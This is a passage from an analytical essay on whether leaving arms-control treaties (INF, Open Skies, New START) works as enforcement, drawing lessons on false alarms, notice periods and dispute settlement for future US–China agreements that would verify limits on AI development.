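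One of their examples is Sweden, which handed two asylum seekers to Egypt in 2001. Egypt tortured them, and the UN Human Rights Committee found Sweden in violation. Sweden largely accepted the finding but said it had sought assurances and visited the men in prison, and it put most of the blame on Egypt. Observers could weigh that excuse against the finding of an independent body. The INF dispute had no such body, so a government that could not check the evidence had to rely on whichever side's account it already found more believable.

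The excuses in Grossman and Van Huyck's model also have limits. Excusable defaults are usually partial, because a bad year justifies paying less but not cancelling the whole debt. Similarly, Russia's flight restrictions gave the United States a much better excuse for restricting Russian flights than for leaving Open Skies. An excuse also justifies only actions taken for that reason, so Russia's missile could not excuse leaving the INF Treaty because of China.

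Evidence can also emerge after a state has left a treaty. The missile fragments from Ukraine gave outsiders evidence in 2025 that they had lacked in 2019, and a government that had thought less of the United States for leaving the INF Treaty now has some reason to reconsider. But later evidence does little to help a state that needed partners in the meantime.

### Experiments on broken promises

Experiments can isolate the effect of a broken promise because the researcher decides what each respondent learns. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports an experiment in which 1,098 Americans read about a hypothetical treaty where South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that an independent organisation had found South Korea in compliance, and others that it had found a violation. All then judged whether South Korea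 would keep a new treaty protecting historical artifacts in wartime. The violation lowered their confidence by 23.3 percentage points. A parallel survey asked 1,000 South Koreans what they thought Americans would believe, and the violation lowered their estimates of Americans' confidence by 12.6 points.

The study also varied the subject of the new treaty. After a violation, Americans were 4.7 points more confident about the artifacts treaty than about another treaty on prisoners, and 10 points more confident about a treaty on tariffs than about the artifacts treaty. South Koreans expected no significant difference between artifacts and tariffs. So people may overestimate how much breaking a treaty will hurt their country's credibility in other areas. But nobody judged the tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had complied, so the higher confidence may only mean that Americans think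 states keep trade promises more often.

In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The build-up was the same in both versions, so only the broken commitment differed. Reading about the commitment reduced belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who found those promises believable fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drops were 0.16 points and 5 percentage points, and the 5-percentage-point drop was not statistically significant.

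So observers may judge a rival more harshly than a friend for the same act. This fits how NATO governments and China interpreted the INF exit, although their interests could also explain it. The broken commitment reduced respondents' trust but had no significant effect on their willingness to work with the Chinese or Japanese government. On that measure and three others, Takei found no sign that it hurt China more than Japan.

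Leaders will also be slower to leave a treaty if they expect voters to punish them for it. Levin and Kobayashi (2022, *The art of uncommitment*) ran two experiments with representative American samples and found that presidents lose support when they end an alliance, even if they follow the legal procedure. The loss was larger and lasted longer when respondents saw the ally as loyal or similar to the United States, or when experts widely opposed the decision.

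Giving a reason for leaving can reduce that damage. In an experiment after the 2018 midterm elections, 862 Americans read that the United States was considering leaving an economic organisation that had disappointed it. Of those given no reason, 12% favoured leaving, compared with 25% of those told that the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Before the 2020 election, the same researchers ran a second experiment with 2,826 people, in which a presidential candidate boasted of having left several organisations, including NATO. Saying that these organisations did not advance American interests raised approval of the withdrawals by about 6 percentage points.

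The second experiment also tested a deliberately dull reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. On three of the four questions, its effect did not differ significantly from that of the national-interest reason. If voters respond to almost any reason, a leader has a motive to offer one whether or not it is true, and foreign governments should infer little from hearing one.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

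None of these experiments tested whether observers forgive a state for leaving a treaty because the other side cheated first. Levin and Kobayashi come closest, but their experiment involved a disloyal ally rather than a treaty partner that broke the rules, and they measured what voters thought of their own president. The Korean study and Takei's were both about states that broke commitments themselves.

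Researchers could test this directly by describing a treaty between two countries, A and B, to survey respondents in another country. One group would read that B had complied, the second that neutral inspectors had confirmed a violation by B, and the third that A had accused B of a violation based on secret intelligence and B had denied it. Half of each group would also read that A left the treaty, and half that A stayed. Everyone would then say how likely A was to keep a new agreement with their own country if their country kept it too.

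The difference between the answers for leaving and for staying measures how much exit damages A's reputation in each situation. If the damage is large when B complied and close to zero when inspectors confirmed the violation, then enforcement is excusable in Grossman and Van Huyck's sense. The result for secret intelligence would show how far exit is still excused when no outsider can check the claim that B broke the treaty. To separate enforcement from opportunism, the researcher could also vary whether the treaty had become inconvenient for A.

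Takei calculated that detecting a fairly small effect takes about 392 people in each group. Comparing the reputational damage from exit in two situations would take about twice as many per group, because the damage in each situation is itself a difference between two groups. With six groups, that comes to roughly 4,700 people, which is large for a survey experiment but feasible. Recruiting enough officials who negotiate treaties would be much harder, and their judgement matters most.

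## Did leaving work, and have milder penalties worked better?

Leaving a treaty to enforce it can succeed in several ways. It might bring the violator back into compliance, or at least penalize it for cheating. It might also free the departing country from limits that nobody else was observing, or discourage other governments from cheating on their own treaties. Neither American exit brought Russia back into compliance. Russia kept the 9M729 missile and later fired it at Ukraine, and it eventually left Open Skies. The results on the other aims are more mixed.

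### Russia's moratorium

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to make the same promise. The United States and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost immediately. They argued that Russia was already breaking its own moratorium by deploying the 9M729 (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Russia did not count that missile because it still maintained that its range was only 480 km. Under the offer, the United States would therefore have given up missiles it had not yet built, while Russia kept the ones that had started the dispute.

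In October 2020 Putin also offered inspections. NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, and Russia could check that the American launchers in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles. This went further than the display of January 2019, and it came after the United States had left, so a defender of the exit can argue that leaving helped bring it about. But NATO's inspections would only have shown that the missile was absent from Kaliningrad, and a 9M729 can reach Warsaw from the Russian mainland.

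In December 2021 Russia proposed a different rule, under which neither country would deploy such missiles abroad, or anywhere at home from which they could hit the other's territory. This would have favored Russia, because a missile in western Russia with a range of 2,000 km can hit Berlin but not the United States. Russia could have kept its missiles aimed at Europe, while the United States could have put none there to match them. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles anyway, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

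None of these offers would have required Russia to destroy any of its 9M729 missiles. The United States told its allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of them. Liang reports that there may since have been a fifth, which is slow growth given that Russia no longer had to hide them.

Russia formally ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Foreign Ministry said that American missiles were on their way to Europe and Asia and that the conditions for the moratorium "have disappeared", as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*. Putin had threatened to do this in 2024, after the United States announced plans to station missiles in Germany, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). By the time he did, Russia had a new missile to deploy.

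### The Oreshnik

*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes the Oreshnik as a ballistic missile probably made from the first two stages of a Yars, a Russian intercontinental missile, with a new payload. It can carry up to six nuclear warheads or containers of metal darts. With several warheads, it probably has a range of about 3,500 km, well inside the band that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia first used it in November 2024, firing one with 36 inert darts at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin said on 1 August 2025, three days before the moratorium ended, that serial production had begun.

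Lewis and two colleagues used satellite pictures to identify a former airfield near Krichev, Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border, as a likely base for the Oreshnik missile. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Russian brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). The following month the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carried a Belarusian statement that the system was there and protecting the western edge of Russia's alliance. Moving a missile with a 3,500-kilometre range five kilometres over the border adds almost nothing to its reach, so the purpose of the base is probably political.

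Critics of the INF exit can cite the Oreshnik as the outcome they warned about. While the treaty was in force, Russia concealed the 9M729 and lied about its range. After the exit, it could show on television a nuclear-capable missile of a type the treaty had banned, and station it in a neighbouring country.

However, Russia might have been able to deploy something quite like the Oreshnik without leaving the INF Treaty, as long as it counted each one against the limits on long-range weapons. The American government has said that Russia developed the Oreshnik from the RS-26, which it had tested at full payload to a little over 2,000 km while the treaty was still in force. But the treaty measured a new ballistic missile's range by the longest distance it had flown, and Russia had also flown the RS-26 more than 5,500 km with a lighter load, so it qualified as an intercontinental missile. The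 State Department accepted this. Its 2018 compliance report, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, refers to "the RS-26 ICBM" and distinguishes it from the illegal cruise missile.

Still, Russia reportedly shelved the RS-26 in 2018 to save money for other weapons, and revived the design only after the treaty ended. The exit probably made the Oreshnik easier and cheaper to field, but whether it made the missile possible is less clear.

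### What the United States gained

The exit ended a one-sided restraint. The United States had designed its new Precision Strike Missile with a maximum range of 499 km, one kilometre below the treaty's limit. In October 2021, it flew one of these missiles further than that. Several other systems followed that the treaty would have banned, or whose legality would at least have been disputed.

| American system | What it is | Where it has gone |
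|---|---|---|
| Typhon | Ground launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 interceptors | The Philippines in 2024, Australia and Japan in 2025 |
| Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon | Very fast ground-launched missile | Australia in July 2025 |
| Mk 70 | A naval launcher packed into a container | The Danish island of Bornholm, for an exercise in September 2023 |

Both the Typhon and the Mk 70 are versions of the Mk 41, the launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. By September 2025 the United States had not tested a Tomahawk from the Mk 70, but Liang thinks the launcher could almost certainly fire one. Russia also said, correctly, that testing the Precision Strike Missile from the HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that the US Army uses widely, would have made every HIMARS illegal under the old treaty. This shows how much the treaty had prevented.

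Alexander Lanoszka and others who wanted the United States free to compete in Asia largely got what they wanted, but the United States did not send the Typhon launcher abroad until April 2024, more than four and a half years after the treaty ended. It went to the Philippines, where it can threaten Chinese forces but does little to punish Russia. Missiles in Japan could threaten Russia's Far East, and Moscow's protests suggest that it minds them somewhat. But the 9M729 mainly threatens Europe, where Russia would have felt a penalty most.

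### The missiles that did not go to Europe

NATO gave up part of that penalty five weeks before the exit took effect. The Congressional Research Service records that NATO defence ministers, meeting in late June 2019, confirmed that the alliance had "no intention to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe". NATO would "not mirror what Russia does". The ministers listed exercises, surveillance, missile defences and conventional forces as possible responses, but gave no details.

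NATO's members had good reasons to rule out new nuclear missiles in Europe. No European government had offered to host them, and an argument over nuclear bases might have divided the alliance more than the 9M729 did. But in 1979, when the Soviet Union was deploying new intermediate-range missiles, NATO agreed to accept American ones in Europe and to negotiate at the same time. The first American missiles arrived in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985 and two years later agreed to abolish the whole class of missiles. In 2019, the Russian government knew that it would not face nuclear missiles of this kind, and it had some reason to doubt that it would face conventional ones.

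In July 2024 Joe Biden's administration announced that, starting in 2026, it would station an American unit in Germany with Typhon launchers for conventional missiles until the Europeans had developed their own weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump's administration effectively dropped the plan, and it was also moving to withdraw thousands of troops from Germany. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said that this "tears this capability gap open again" (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*).

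One reported reason for the decision counts against seeing the INF exit as enforcement. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relays a media report that Pentagon officials feared the missiles would provoke Russia. Großwald's *European Deep Strike* (2026), a trade publication's running record of such programmes, traces the report to Politico and adds a second reason, that the war with Iran had used up American missile stocks. If the fear of provoking Russia mattered, then Russia deterred the penalty instead of being deterred by it. But the depleted stocks would be enough to explain the decision, and Trump also wanted Europeans to pay for their own defence.

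Germany then decided to buy the missiles itself. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told parliament on 9 July 2026 that he had settled the purchase at a NATO summit in Ankara. German officials said Washington had promised formal approval in August, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). By 7 November neither government had published an approval. Großwald reports that, according to internal German documents, the first missile would arrive in 2031 instead of 2029 as planned, and the launchers would cost about twice what Berlin had budgeted. The manufacturer has been making about 60 Tomahawks a year. It has a contract to raise that to more than 1,000, but the American armed forces are ahead of Germany in the queue.

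If the missiles do arrive in 2031, they will come twelve years after the United States left the treaty. Few governments plan that far ahead. In the treaty game, a government must put a weight of at least 0.5 on the future to be deterred from cheating, and a delay that long raises the minimum to about 0.95, even when everyone sees the cheating immediately.

Europeans are also spending heavily on missiles of their own, and in July 2026 twelve allies pledged about $51 billion over ten years. The obvious reason is the war in Ukraine, not the INF exit. The treaty had never bound Britain, France or Germany, so they could have built such missiles without an American exit. Germany's purchase from the United States did require the exit, because the treaty barred the United States from producing a ground-launched Tomahawk for anyone.

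### How Open Skies ended

Russia did not leave Open Skies when the United States did. Late in 2020, it asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington and would keep letting Russian crews photograph American bases in Europe. The worry about pictures was reasonable because, although only members had a right to copies, most were American allies that regularly shared intelligence with Washington.

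Russia said it had not received the guarantees it wanted, and on 15 January 2021 it announced that it would begin the procedure for leaving. Biden became president five days later, and Russian officials signalled that they might stay if the United States came back.

On 27 May the State Department told Russia that the United States would not rejoin. It said Russia had done nothing to return to compliance, and that Russia's recent conduct towards Ukraine, where it had massed troops that spring, did not show an interest in building confidence. The United States also faced practical obstacles to rejoining, since the Air Force was already retiring its two observation aircraft and the administration might have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On 7 June Putin signed the law on leaving the treaty, and Russia was out by 18 December.

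Biden might well have stayed in the treaty if Trump had not left it, but staying in despite some violations is much easier to defend than returning while they continue. Rejoining without a Russian concession would have looked like lifting the penalty for nothing. Russia, meanwhile, had less reason to make concessions to a country that no longer admitted its aircraft. Each government was waiting for the other to move first. The exit was easy to reverse on paper, since the treaty still existed, but politically it was close to permanent.

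By leaving Open Skies, the United States lost about ten flights a year over Russia and Belarus, and its seat on the commission where members argued about restrictions. Its allies lost more when Russia left, because they could no longer fly over Russia. Russia's exit came less than ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. Observation flights are meant to watch for troops gathering near a border, and allies could have used them that winter to check what Washington was telling them about a coming invasion. It is uncertain how much the allies missed the flights, because commercial satellites photographed the Russian build-up clearly and newspapers printed the pictures. Marshall Billingslea had predicted roughly this when he called the treaty obsolete.

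The US exit from Open Skies penalized Russia only by ending its flights over the United States, which numbered about four a year and were a small share of its total. Russia gave up the rest voluntarily. The exit did free the United States from having to admit Russian aircraft.

The threat of leaving may have achieved more than leaving did. Russia's best concessions on Open Skies were the longer flight over Kaliningrad and the promise about military exercises. It made both in early 2020, after the press had reported that Washington was considering an exit. Russia held its first public display connected with the 9M729 missile in January 2019, during the 60 days the United States had given it to comply. These concessions were small, and the missile display was probably deceptive. But once the United States had left, Russia could no longer save the treaties by making more concessions.

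### Did the exits deter anyone else?

Deterrence is hard to observe because nobody can count violations that did not happen. Russia, the one country certain to have noticed both exits, refused in 2022 to let American inspectors resume their work under New START. It had strong reasons to refuse during its war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming. Still, exits that did not deter Russia, the country they penalized, are unlikely to have deterred others much.

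There were also few other governments for the exits to deter. China had no comparable treaty with the United States that it could break. A future violator would first have to sign an agreement, and it would then see that Russia had kept its missile, faced no new American missiles in Europe for at least seven years, and lost a few observation flights.

### Staying in the treaty: the Krasnoyarsk radar

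Those who think the United States should have stayed usually cite the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States found the radar in 1983 but kept observing the treaty. The Soviet Union first said the radar was for tracking satellites, and in 1987 it let a group of American congressmen visit the site. It then tried to bargain, complaining about American radars in Greenland and England much as Russia later complained about the launchers in Romania. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

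The United States did not accept a trade. In August 1988 it said it could not conclude any new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and it kept the option of declaring a material breach. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a plain violation. The two countries signed the first START treaty in 1991.

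The United States penalised the Soviet Union by withholding an agreement that Moscow wanted. This has a practical advantage over leaving because the violator can get the agreement by complying, and in the meantime both sides keep whatever protection the old treaty still offers. The United States could also still threaten a harsher response.

It required patience. About five and a half years passed between the first American complaint about the 9M729 and Trump's announcement that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. On the same schedule, the United States would have left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty around the end of 1988, less than a year before the Soviets admitted their violation. Nobody could have known then that the admission was coming, and waiting was riskier with the 9M729 because Russia was already fielding it.

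The change in Soviet leadership could also explain the result. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, after the United States had found the radar. He had not ordered it, he wanted to cut military spending, and by 1989 he was disowning much of what earlier Soviet leaders had done. One of those earlier leaders might have kept the radar and done without the new treaty. The penalty probably helped by giving Gorbachev a reason to act on this violation in particular and an argument to use against his generals, but he was already open to giving up the radar.

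### Countermeasures under New START

New START is a test case for penalties milder than withdrawal. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022, and the United States formally found Russia in violation in January 2023.

In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia stopped sending data about its forces, notifications of their movements, and telemetry (the signals a missile transmits during a test flight). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include France and Britain. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia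 Concerning the Expiration* (2026) still justified the suspension partly with complaints about how the treaty had been working.

The United States did not leave New START. It called Russia's suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and keeping Russian inspectors out. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* reports that the United States said it could restore full cooperation if Russia complied. These steps were close to textbook countermeasures, since each matched something Russia had done and the United States could reverse all of them within days.

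The milder penalty did not restore compliance. Russia never readmitted inspectors or resumed its data exchanges. It is hard to see how the penalty could have worked, because Putin's main demand had nothing to do with the treaty. Losing some information about American forces mattered little to him compared with what he hoped to gain in Ukraine, and an American withdrawal from the treaty would not have mattered much more.

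The milder response did more or less preserve the treaty's most important obligation, the limits on warheads and launchers, for three years without inspections. Russia had said it would keep to the limits, and in the following years the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them, although it could not exclude a small excess. An American exit in 2023 would have released Russia from this legal obligation and given the United States less reason to stay near the limits too. Russia might have stayed near them anyway, because it was spending its money on the war.

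New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its term ran out, not because of the countermeasures. The treaty allowed one extension of five years, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021. Moscow had offered to keep observing the main limits for another year if Washington did too. Trump declined on the day of expiry, writing that, rather than extend New START, experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

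His administration also had objections that would have applied even if Russia had complied perfectly. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament the next day that New START had ignored Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons. He called this an "intolerable disadvantage" and also wanted to deal with China's growing arsenal, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Bolton had made a similar complaint about the INF Treaty.

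What followed was confused. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said "I know of no such agreement" (RFE/RL, *New START*). In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not discussing arms control and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. By late September the Kremlin was saying talks should have started "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

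### The penalty or the politics?

It is tempting to conclude from Krasnoyarsk that milder penalties work better than leaving. But the two clear successes here, the dismantled radar and the INF Treaty itself, both came under Gorbachev. The failures all came under Putin, and they include two exits and one set of careful countermeasures. The American response varied a good deal among the failures and the result hardly did. On this evidence, who governs in Moscow and what he wants from Washington matter more to compliance than the choice of penalty. (There are only five cases, and one man accounts for three of them, so this is not much evidence.)

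The choice of penalty matters more for how much of the treaty survives. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted more than a decade after the radar dispute, and New START's limits stayed in force after its inspections stopped. When the United States left the INF Treaty, it ended all of Russia's obligations under the treaty along with its own. Its exit from Open Skies eventually led to Russia leaving too.

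Defenders of the INF exit reply that there was nothing left to preserve. They argue that a treaty only one side keeps is worse for that side than no treaty, because it restricts the honest party and rewards the other for lying. They can fairly add that New START is a poor comparison, because Russia broke that treaty's inspection rules but roughly kept to its limits, whereas it broke the central rule of the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile.

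This reply is strong, but it treats a partly broken treaty as if it were wholly broken. While the treaty lasted, it still weakly restrained Russia, which concealed its cruise missile, fielded only four battalions of it, and had to call the RS-26 an intercontinental weapon. Critics are therefore right that leaving freed Russia to deploy openly, but they assume that Russia would otherwise have kept hiding the missile, which is doubtful after February 2022. Russia shut out New START inspectors to gain leverage over Ukraine, and it might have renounced the INF Treaty, which it disliked far more, for the same reason.

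If so, the exit ended the INF Treaty perhaps three or four years sooner. In that time, Russia could work openly on missiles it had already partly developed, and the United States got a head start on missiles it did not send abroad until 2024. Neither gain looks decisive. The defenders' reply hardly applies to Open Skies, because Russia was not complying fully but still admitted nearly all the flights other members requested, and it now admits none.

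## What follows for AI agreements that depend on verification?

The United States and China have not yet agreed on any limit on AI that either could verify, but they have started to discuss the risks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced that they had agreed to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

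Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

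The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said more specifically that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

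Rules for AI-enabled weapons would be very hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, rates several kinds of AI agreement by how well states could verify them. Rules for AI-enabled weapons scored lowest, with "very limited" verifiability now and "limited" verifiability even after five years of serious effort. The dispute over the American launchers in Romania involved the same difficulty, because Russian observers could look at a launcher but not at its software.

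### What inspectors would look for

Rules about what data centres may compute have better prospects. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance with such rules in 2025 but probably could within about five years if they worked at it. Satellites and spies can show where a state is building data centres and how much electricity they use, but they can't reliably show what the chips are doing, so the state being checked has to help. In one scheme, it would install verification hardware in its data centres, and the two sides would build one separate data centre, inspected and trusted by both, to check computations without revealing the secrets in them.

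The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement that relies on inspections of this kind. Its researchers think superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before knowing how to control it. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable. The researchers accept that no government is ready to sign. But any agreement to limit AI development would face many of the same problems with violations, so the draft is useful even to readers who think its aim is too drastic.

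The draft would have inspectors check where AI chips are, how much computing power goes into training new models, and what researchers are working on.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would use sales records, electricity data, intelligence and tips from insiders to find existing chips. New chips would be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them. Signs of a violation would include an undeclared cluster, or chips that left the factory and never reached a monitored site.

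The limits on training are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the banned level, so the draft can leave such small groups alone. A group of 1,600 would reach it in about two weeks.

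Research is the hardest of the three to check. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since either would let a cheater do more with less hardware. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The draft would also offer asylum to people who reported violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

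Much of the evidence would be ambiguous. A data centre that serves an existing model to customers uses the same chips as one that trains a new model. Training requires much faster connections between chips, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could allow only slow connections. They could also require operators to declare what each group of chips was doing, then rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. A mismatch might reveal a secret training run, but faulty equipment or a careless record might also cause one.

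Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at the gate of a missile plant could weigh the vehicles that came out and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity, heat and network traffic, but they could miss its product, a trained model, if someone carried it out on a small drive.

### How often would an alarm be wrong?

Suppose that 10% of parties cheat, and that monitoring raises an alarm for 90% of cheaters and 5% of honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, 90 of the 100 cheaters and 45 of the 900 honest parties would trigger an alarm. One third of the alarms (45 of 135) would be false, so a government that left the agreement after every alarm would be leaving an honest partner a third of the time.

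A second check, with the same error rates but independent of the first, changes this a great deal:

| Result of the checks | Cheaters | Honest parties | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Two alarms | 81 | about 2 | 97% |
| An alarm, then a clear result | 9 | about 43 | 17% |

The second check has a cost, because requiring two alarms means catching only 81 of the 100 cheaters instead of 90. It also has to be really independent. Suppose half of the honest parties that set off the first alarm also set off the second, perhaps because the same faulty meter feeds both checks. Two alarms would then mean cheating only 78% of the time. If two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant, a second report adds almost nothing. (The allied agencies that checked American material on the 9M729 may have had a mild version of this problem.)

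The result also depends on how common cheating is. If only 1% of parties cheat, a party is about 15% likely to be cheating after one alarm and just over 75% likely after two independent alarms. An observer who already distrusts a rival will therefore find the same alarm more convincing than a neutral observer would.

Inspectors would also repeat their checks. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest party has a 46% chance of setting off at least one in a year. If a response requires two independent alarms in the same month, an honest party has about a 3% chance of facing a response in a year.

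*中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, retells a CNN investigation into an apparent false alarm in the spring of 2026. In this account, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting intelligence report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. If the account is right, the senior analyst's second check prevented an armed confrontation.

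Huxiu also reports that the two governments had not settled who would decide which threats are serious enough to report through the new incident channel. If each side decides for itself, the channel may end up like the exchanges over the 9M729, in which one government supplied details and the other said the case was closed.

### What the nuclear exits suggest

In the INF dispute, secret evidence convinced the NATO allies who saw it but few other governments. MIRI's draft would improve on this in one way, by requiring its technical body to give everything it learned to both the United States and China. If either country accused the other, the accused would see the inspectors' data, but not what the accuser's own spies had found. The draft doesn't guarantee other members this access, so in a dispute between the two powers they could be in much the same position as Malaysia in 2018.

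If the two sides disputed a declared computation, neutral experts could rerun it in a data centre that both sides trusted and announce whether the declaration was true, without publishing the model or the monitoring method. The United States had no comparable way to prove the 9M729's range to outsiders without revealing something about how it had tracked the missile. But rerunning computations only works for chips that inspectors already know about.

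Notice periods are a problem because AI changes quickly. Both the INF Treaty and Open Skies required six months' notice. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. So an injured party that had to keep complying for six months after giving notice might lose its whole lead to a cheater. Scher and colleagues also cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of roughly 400 over the five and a half years that Washington complained about the 9M729 before Trump announced the INF exit.

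A ban on research would slow this down if everyone obeyed it, but the suspected party may not be obeying it. A shorter notice period is risky because it leaves less time to discover that the alarm was false. The agreement could make inspections and temporary measures very fast while keeping withdrawal slow.

The leading state may also have the most to gain from leaving. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their proposal. Bessent said in May 2026 that he doubted there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After Shenzhen he said that American companies needed to keep their lead. If a country with such views left an agreement and cited Chinese cheating, it would do badly on at least one of the five tests of motive, because it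 would lose little by leaving, and others would suspect opportunism even if the accusation were true.

A state that is behind has a strong reason to cheat in secret, because the agreement would otherwise keep it behind. So the leader may often be right about the violation and still welcome the excuse to leave, as some American officials seem to have done in 2018.

Finally, leaving an AI agreement may be impossible to undo. When the INF Treaty ended, Russia had already deployed the 9M729, but the United States still needed years to field its own missiles. Both countries could in principle have destroyed their missiles later. A state that left an AI agreement with 100,000 H100s running could pass the draft's banned level of training in under six hours. Passing that level would not in itself be a catastrophe, because companies had already trained well-known models above it when MIRI wrote the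 draft. A run 1,000 times larger would take the same chips about eight months. But nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and once copies of a trained model have spread, deleting one of them does little to reverse the release.

### How MIRI's draft would have handled the two exits

The draft is meant to make leaving rare. Its first article commits the parties to a dispute-settlement process to "minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". The coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and if those failed, it could disrupt a project by other means. In both American exits, the United States made the accusation and chose the penalty, and no neutral body examined either. Requiring a dispute process first would have been an improvement, provided that the process could reach a decision.

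The rules for inspecting suspected sites make that doubtful. A party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The article on challenge inspections makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Both the accuser and the accused would also have to approve the inspectors.

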